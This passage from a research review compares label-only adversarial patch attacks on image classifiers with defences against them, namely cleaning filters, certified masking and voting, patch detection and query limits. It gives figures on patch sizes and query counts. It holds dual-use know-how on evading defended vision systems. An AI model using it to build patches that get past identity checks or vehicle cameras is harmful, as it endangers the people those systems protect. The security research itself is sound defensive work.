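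The success rates therefore measure different things. DevoPatch starts from a patch that succeeds, so its 100% includes images on which it needed a patch far larger than Patch-RS's 10.05% limit. Patch-RS's 55.4% is the share of images it could flip within that limit. If only half of DevoPatch's patches were smaller than the limit, it would score about 50% under the same rule, below Patch-RS. Chen and colleagues don't report the distribution of patch areas needed to make this comparison. In targeted attacks, Patch-RS succeeds on only 0.1% of images, so DevoPatch would almost certainly do better under any reasonable limit.

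DevoPatch's advantage in queries over TPA is also smaller than it looks. Chen and colleagues report that DevoPatch needs a tenth as many queries for a targeted attack on ResNet-152 (1,262 against 12,614). If each of TPA's failed attacks used the full 50,000 queries, failures account for about 9,000 of its average, and successful attacks averaged about 4,400. DevoPatch's average includes no failures and counts queries only up to the last improvement.

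Jiang and colleagues' test of BSCA avoids most of these problems because it compares the same attack with and without scores. Losing scores also appears to matter least in this test. But BSCA is untargeted, and in the image tests untargeted attacks lost much less than targeted ones, so the 10-point drop is weak evidence of how much targeted attacks would lose.

### The missing experiment

A clean test on images would use one search, one set of images and one limit on patch area, and would change only what the model returns. Patch-RS would suit it well because its patch size is fixed in advance. A researcher could attack 1,000 images on ResNet-50 with squares of 20, 40, 71 and 110 pixels, which would cover the sizes in both Croce and colleagues' and Chen and colleagues' tests. Each attack would run in four versions:

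- with the scores of all classes
- with the top label and its score
- with the label alone, converted by label smoothing
- with the label alone, using noisy copies to estimate a score as Ilyas and colleagues did.

The difference between the first and third versions would show what Patch-RS loses if nobody adapts it. The fourth would show how much of that loss an attacker can recover by using queries. With 1,000 images, a success rate near 50% has a standard error of 1.6 percentage points, so a difference of 10 points would be easy to detect.

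DevoPatch would need the opposite test, in which the attacker is given scores. The search could still rank rectangles by area but, when two were almost the same size, keep the one with the higher score for the target class. This would show whether scores help an attacker who starts with a successful patch. They might help DevoPatch much less than they help Patch-RS, because DevoPatch already measures its progress by area.

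The computation required is modest. Running four versions at four sizes, with 50,000 queries on each of 1,000 images, would take at most 800 million queries. At the speed Chen and colleagues report for DevoPatch, one GPU would need about three weeks, or less if each attack stopped when it succeeded.

No patch study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have run this experiment. Recent label-only research, including GuidedRay by Yuan and colleagues, has mostly dealt with changes to the whole image. *Accelerating Targeted Hard-Label Adversarial Attacks in Low-Query Black-Box Settings* (2025) starts from a target-class image, as DevoPatch does, but changes the whole image to bring it closer to the victim image. In that paper, "patch-based" describes a part of the search that adjusts the image one region at a time.

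The closest substitute is still Ilyas and colleagues' whole-image test, in which the median query count rose more than 200-fold. BSCA's query count rose by only a third. The two tests differ in almost every respect, including the goal of the attack, so the increase for a patch attack on images could fall between these figures or outside them.

### Do image-recognition services return scores?

Much of the case for studying label-only attacks depends on the claim that real systems hide their scores. Brendel and colleagues wrote in 2017 that confidence scores were unavailable in most real-world scenarios. Chen and colleagues call scores hard to get, and Jiang and colleagues write that they are increasingly difficult to obtain. Neither later paper supports this with a survey of actual services.

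At least one major service, Microsoft's Custom Vision, returns a probability with each label. Developers can use this number to ignore uncertain answers or send them to a person for checking. There is less reason to show it in a consumer product such as Google Photos, and someone observing a car or a locked door may see only what it does.

The label-only results are therefore the relevant ones for a finished device or app that shows one answer. They understate the danger to an interface like Custom Vision's, because an attacker could use the scores it returns to run Patch-RS or TPA as designed.

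## Defences and the value of hiding scores

Besides hiding its scores, a model's owner can clean each picture before classifying it, use a classifier that small patches provably cannot fool, check pictures for patches, or monitor the queries. Chen and colleagues tested DevoPatch against two cleaning filters and two classifiers of the provable kind:

| Network | Defence | Pictures mislabelled without an attack | Untargeted area | Queries | Targeted area | Queries |
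|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | None | 0% | 10.00% | 1,350 | 23.78% | 1,262 |
| ResNet-152 | Digital Watermarking | 0.4% | 10.00% | 1,347 | 23.78% | 1,263 |
| ResNet-152 | Local Gradient Smoothing | 3.1% | 9.87% | 1,384 | 23.63% | 1,281 |
| ResNet-50 | Derandomized Smoothing | 10.0% | 9.80% | 1,159 | 22.72% | 1,232 |
| ECViT-B | ECViT | 2.9% | 17.43% | 1,181 | 26.11% | 1,139 |

Every attack succeeded, but DevoPatch starts with a patch that already fools the model, even if the model is defended, so only the patch area can show whether a defence helped.

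### Cleaning the picture

Local Gradient Smoothing measures how sharply colours change from one pixel to the next, then fades the small blocks of the picture where the changes are strongest. Patches made with a network's gradients tend to contain many such blocks, because the attack adjusts each pixel separately without keeping neighbouring pixels similar. In an invented example, the brightness of five neighbouring pixels, on a scale from 0 to 255, is 120, 123, 125, 124, 128 in a photograph and 0, 255, 240, 12, 255 in an optimised patch.

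DevoPatch copies its pixels from a photograph, so colours inside the patch change as gradually as in any other photograph. They change abruptly only at the border, which makes up 280 of the 5,041 pixels, or about 6%, in a 71-by-71-pixel square. Ordinary pictures contain many similar edges.

Digital Watermarking uses the classifier's gradients to find the pixels that most influence the label, then removes unusually dense clusters of them. A dog's head from a photograph probably produces much the same pattern of influential pixels as a dog in an unaltered picture. The patch areas with and without this filter are equal to two decimal places, which is consistent with the filter leaving nearly every picture unchanged. Chen and colleagues also say that one possible reason their patches escape both filters is that they are parts of natural images.

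HardBeat's patches may be easier to clean because the search starts with mostly extreme colours, so neighbouring values initially differ by about 0.49 on average, nearly half the full range. But Tao and colleagues did not test either filter. Attackers who know about a filter can also design patches to get past it. *MRCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier experiments in which both filters were vulnerable.

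### Certification by masking

A certified defence comes with a proof that, for a particular picture, no patch up to a stated size can change the label. The proof holds for any patch content and position, even against an attacker who knows everything about the model, so it also covers attackers who see only the label. Researchers report certified accuracy, the share of test pictures that the defended model labels correctly and for which the proof succeeds.

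Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2021), in *PatchCleanser*, obtain this proof by covering parts of the picture. They normally use 36 square masks, spaced so that at least one covers the whole patch wherever it is. For a 32-by-32-pixel patch on a 224-by-224 picture, their formula gives masks of 64 by 64 pixels. The defence has two rounds:

1. It classifies the picture once with each mask. If all 36 labels agree, it returns that label.
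2. If they disagree, it takes each mask that produced a minority label, leaves it in place and adds every mask in turn as a second one. If all the resulting labels match the minority label, it returns that label. If no minority label passes this test, it returns the majority label.

Suppose a patch makes a classifier label a dog "cat". Most masks miss the patch and the label stays "cat", but the mask that covers the patch gives "dog". Adding a second mask to that masked image still gives "dog", so the defence returns "dog". Another mask might cover only part of the patch and give "fox". One of the second masks will then cover the whole patch and give "dog", so the labels disagree and the defence rejects "fox".

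This works whenever the network recognises the dog in the original picture behind every possible pair of masks, so Xiang and colleagues certify a picture by checking that condition. The defence is slow, at about 0.67 seconds per picture with 36 masks. A version with fewer masks took 0.08 seconds, but certified accuracy on ImageNet against patches covering 2% of the picture fell from 62.2% to 44.3%.

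### Certification by voting

Derandomized Smoothing and ECViT classify many narrow bands of the picture separately and return the label with the most votes. A small patch can affect only the bands it touches. With one band of, say, 25 pixels starting at each of the 224 columns, a patch w pixels wide touches w + 24 bands. Each of these votes can move from the correct label to a wrong one, which reduces the lead by two, so the proof requires

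lead of the correct label > 2(w + 24).

For a patch 32 pixels wide, the correct label must lead by more than 112 of the 224 votes. At 71 pixels, the width of a square with DevoPatch's average untargeted area on ResNet-152, it must lead by more than 190. At 88 pixels or more, even a unanimous vote isn't enough. This fits the measurements of Xiang and colleagues, who found that Derandomized Smoothing had zero certified accuracy against a 96-pixel square.

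### How large a patch the proofs cover

The table compares results on ImageNet against one square patch. PatchCURE is a faster successor to PatchCleanser, and VOT-CrossCert is a voting method.

| Defence | Results from | Accuracy without a patch | Certified, 0.5% patch | Certified, 2% patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Derandomized Smoothing | Xiang and colleagues | 44.4% | – | 14.0% |
| PatchGuard | Xiang and colleagues | 54.6% | – | 26.0% |
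| PatchCleanser | Xiang and colleagues | 83.9% | – | 62.1% |
| VOT-CrossCert | Zhou and colleagues | 71.4% | 50.9% | 41.2% |
| PatchCURE | Zhou and colleagues | 81.4% | 63.5% | 53.4% |
| MRCert | Zhou and colleagues | 81.3% | 57.8% | 39.5% |

The two newest masking methods have lower certified accuracy than PatchCleanser at 2% because they were designed for other goals. PatchCURE is designed for speed, while MRCert can also certify pictures that already contain a patch, which requires testing up to four masks at once.

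DevoPatch's patches are on average five to thirteen times the size of a patch covering 2% of the picture. PatchCleanser's certified accuracy falls to 46.1% for a 64-by-64 square (8.2% of the picture) and to 20.5% for a 112-by-112 square (25%). The larger square requires masks of 130 by 130 pixels, so two of them can hide two thirds of the picture, and the network must recognise the object from the rest. PatchCleanser therefore gives no guarantee for about four pictures in five against a patch of the size DevoPatch typically needs for a targeted attack.

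Certified accuracy also depends on the shape of the patch. On 500 ImageNet pictures, it was 68.2% against a square covering 1% of the picture but 49.8% against any rectangle with at most that area. DevoPatch uses rectangles of any proportions, so a certificate for squares doesn't automatically apply to it.

The proofs are more relevant to face verification, where DevoPatch's patches on one network covered an average of only 2.56% of the picture for dodging and 4.63% for impersonation. However, Chen and colleagues tested certified defences only on ImageNet.

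### Label-only patches against certified defences

DevoPatch did not disprove any certificate, because its average patches were much larger than the certified sizes. On a certified image, the defence stops the search from shrinking the patch below the certified size. The average patch areas don't show how often a 2% patch would have been enough.

ECViT made untargeted attacks somewhat harder, with the average patch covering 17.43% of the picture, compared with 13.84% on the undefended ViT-B. Targeted patches were almost the same size on both models (26.11% and 25.99%), perhaps because a piece of a target-class photograph that covers a quarter of the picture wins the vote in many bands.

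The result for Derandomized Smoothing is harder to interpret. Chen and colleagues report that it mislabelled only 10% of their pictures without an attack. But Xiang and colleagues measured its accuracy on ImageNet at 44.4%, so it should mislabel at least about two fifths of the pictures that an ordinary ResNet-50 gets right. Chen and colleagues may have used easier pictures, or wider bands, which make the classifier more accurate but weaken the guarantee. If so, the defence can do better than it did in their test.

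Tao and colleagues ran PatchCleanser on pictures that already carried HardBeat's patches. It certified 0.17% of them on CIFAR-10 and none on SVHN, a dataset of house-number photographs. These figures don't measure protection, because PatchCleanser is meant to certify clean pictures in advance and then recover their labels if someone adds a patch. When a patch works, most of PatchCleanser's masks don't cover it and the label stays wrong, so the picture fails certification even when the defence would return the correct label.

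A defence can label many more patched pictures correctly than it can certify. In an experiment for MRCert, Zhou and colleagues attacked 500 ImageNet pictures with 32-by-32-pixel patches, after which the undefended network labelled none correctly. PatchCURE labelled 62.2% of the patched pictures correctly but could not certify any of them.

Many of HardBeat's patches had changed the labels of only a few pictures, so effective patches can't explain all of the failures. Tao and colleagues blame the large masks, which also change the labels of clean pictures. Xiang and colleagues certified 78% to 89% of clean CIFAR-10 pictures against patches covering 2.4% of the picture, but they used larger networks, and HardBeat's patches cover 4.79%. Tao and colleagues also compared the classifiers' accuracy with and without PatchCleanser, which is a better measure of protection, and found no improvement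 in most cases.

PatchGuard, the certified defence that Feng and colleagues tested against GRAPHITE, uses a network whose internal features each depend on only a small region of the picture. A single small patch can therefore affect only a few features, and has to push them to unusually high values to change the label. PatchGuard detects and ignores these values. GRAPHITE's scattered pieces can affect many features, so no feature needs an unusually high value for the label to change.

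On 50 pairs of CIFAR-10 pictures, GRAPHITE reached an average transform-robustness of 72.5% against a network defended by PatchGuard. The masks covered 16.5% of the picture, and the attack took 153,400 queries. In 17 cases, the mask covered less than 10% of the picture, and the average transform-robustness was 70.9%. The simulated views were milder than for the traffic signs, with rotations of at most 10 degrees and no changes in lighting. Feng and colleagues don't report the same attack on an undefended network, so it is unclear how much PatchGuard hindered GRAPHITE.

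Masking defences can handle several patches by combining masks, but the guarantees weaken quickly. PatchCleanser certified 63.2% of ImageNet pictures against one square covering 2% of the picture, but only 45.8% against two squares covering 1% each. Neither VOT-CrossCert nor PatchCURE could certify any picture against two patches of 48 by 48 pixels, which together cover 9.2%. GRAPHITE's masks often cover more than this and can have more than two pieces. SparseEvo changes hundreds of separate pixels, which is even further from what these defences are designed for.

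An owner could also retrain the model on patched pictures with their correct labels. Feng and colleagues propose this, as do Tao and colleagues, but neither group tested it. Tao and colleagues warn that it can considerably reduce accuracy on ordinary pictures.

### Finding the patch

SentiNet tries to detect a patch but does not restore the correct label. It cuts out the region that contributed most to the label, pastes it into clean pictures, and checks whether their labels change. A universal patch should change labels far more often than an ordinary piece of a picture.

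Tao and colleagues tested SentiNet on the CIFAR-10 patches that had flipped the predicted label of more than 60% of pictures. It was right 50.5% of the time, which is about as good as guessing if half of the test pictures contained a patch. Tao and colleagues cite a 98.5% detection rate from SentiNet's original paper for Brown and colleagues' white-box patches. They attribute the gap to a weaker link between HardBeat's patches and the target class.

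HardBeat makes each patch for one victim class, which may also affect detection. A patch that turns cats into dogs may do nothing to the trucks and ships on which a detector tests it. SentiNet could have the opposite problem with DevoPatch. A dog's head used as a patch might change many labels when pasted into other pictures, but so might one cut from an ordinary photograph, and SentiNet would have to tell them apart.

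Masks can also provide a guaranteed warning. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2025) compares two methods that classify copies of the picture with different parts covered. The simpler one gives a warning if any copy gets a different label from the full picture. Against patches covering 2% of an ImageNet picture, its certified accuracy was 69.3%, and it gave false alarms on 16.0% of the clean pictures that the model labelled correctly.

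Their own method, HiCert, also gives a warning if the model's confidence is low for any of the copies. With a confidence threshold of 0.8, this raised certified accuracy to 82.0%, close to the model's ordinary accuracy of 82.5%, but also raised the false alarm rate to 48.6%. That rate might be acceptable at a checkpoint where staff can inspect every flagged picture, but not in a photo app. HiCert depends on confidence scores, which the owner can use internally even if the public sees only labels.

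### Watching the queries

Blacklight monitors incoming queries and flags any that closely resemble earlier ones, but Tao and colleagues found that it detected an average of only 0.2% of HardBeat's queries. Their test covered one attack, with 240 queries per patch, so it doesn't show how well monitoring would work against DevoPatch, which sends more than a thousand versions of the same picture.

### Is it worth hiding the scores?

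Hiding scores hampers attacks that need them, such as Patch-RS. Someone who downloads one and runs it unchanged for a targeted attack will probably fail. But hiding scores doesn't stop attacks that need only the predicted label, such as DevoPatch and GRAPHITE, so the model's owner should still assume that a determined attacker can find a patch.

Hiding scores may force the attacker to use a larger patch. This makes it a useful complement to certification, which works best against small patches. A larger patch is also easier for people to notice, but this helps only if someone checks the images.

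Hiding scores also prevents honest users from seeing which answers are uncertain. The service could return "unsure" when the model's confidence falls below a threshold. But an attacker would then learn when a patch had lowered the confidence below that threshold, which is part of the information the owner wanted to hide.

Query limits slow some attacks much more than others. The next table shows how long each attack would take at a fixed number of queries per day.

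| Attack | Queries | Days at 1,000 per day | Days at 100 per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| HardBeat, online test | 240 | 1 | 3 |
| GRAPHITE, one simulated view | 572 | 1 | 6 |
| DevoPatch, targeted, ResNet-152 | 1,262 | 2 | 13 |
| SparseEvo, mask below 1% | 20,000 | 20 | 200 |
| HardBeat, full budget | 50,000 | 50 | 500 |
| GRAPHITE, 100 simulated views | 126,000 | 126 | 1,260 |

A limit of 100 queries a day would make it impractical to design a sticker that works from many viewpoints or to run HardBeat with its full query budget, but it would delay an attack on a single image file by only about two weeks. Under a limit on total queries, DevoPatch would still succeed but end with a larger patch. A limit would also do little against HardBeat on easy class pairs, for which 240 queries can be enough.

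Limits this strict suit a service whose users each upload a few pictures, such as an identity check, but would not work for a company that sorts thousands of photographs a day. They also help only if the attacker cannot spread queries over many accounts and the model runs on the owner's servers. If the classifier is built into a phone, a camera or a car, whoever has the device may be able to query it as often as they like.
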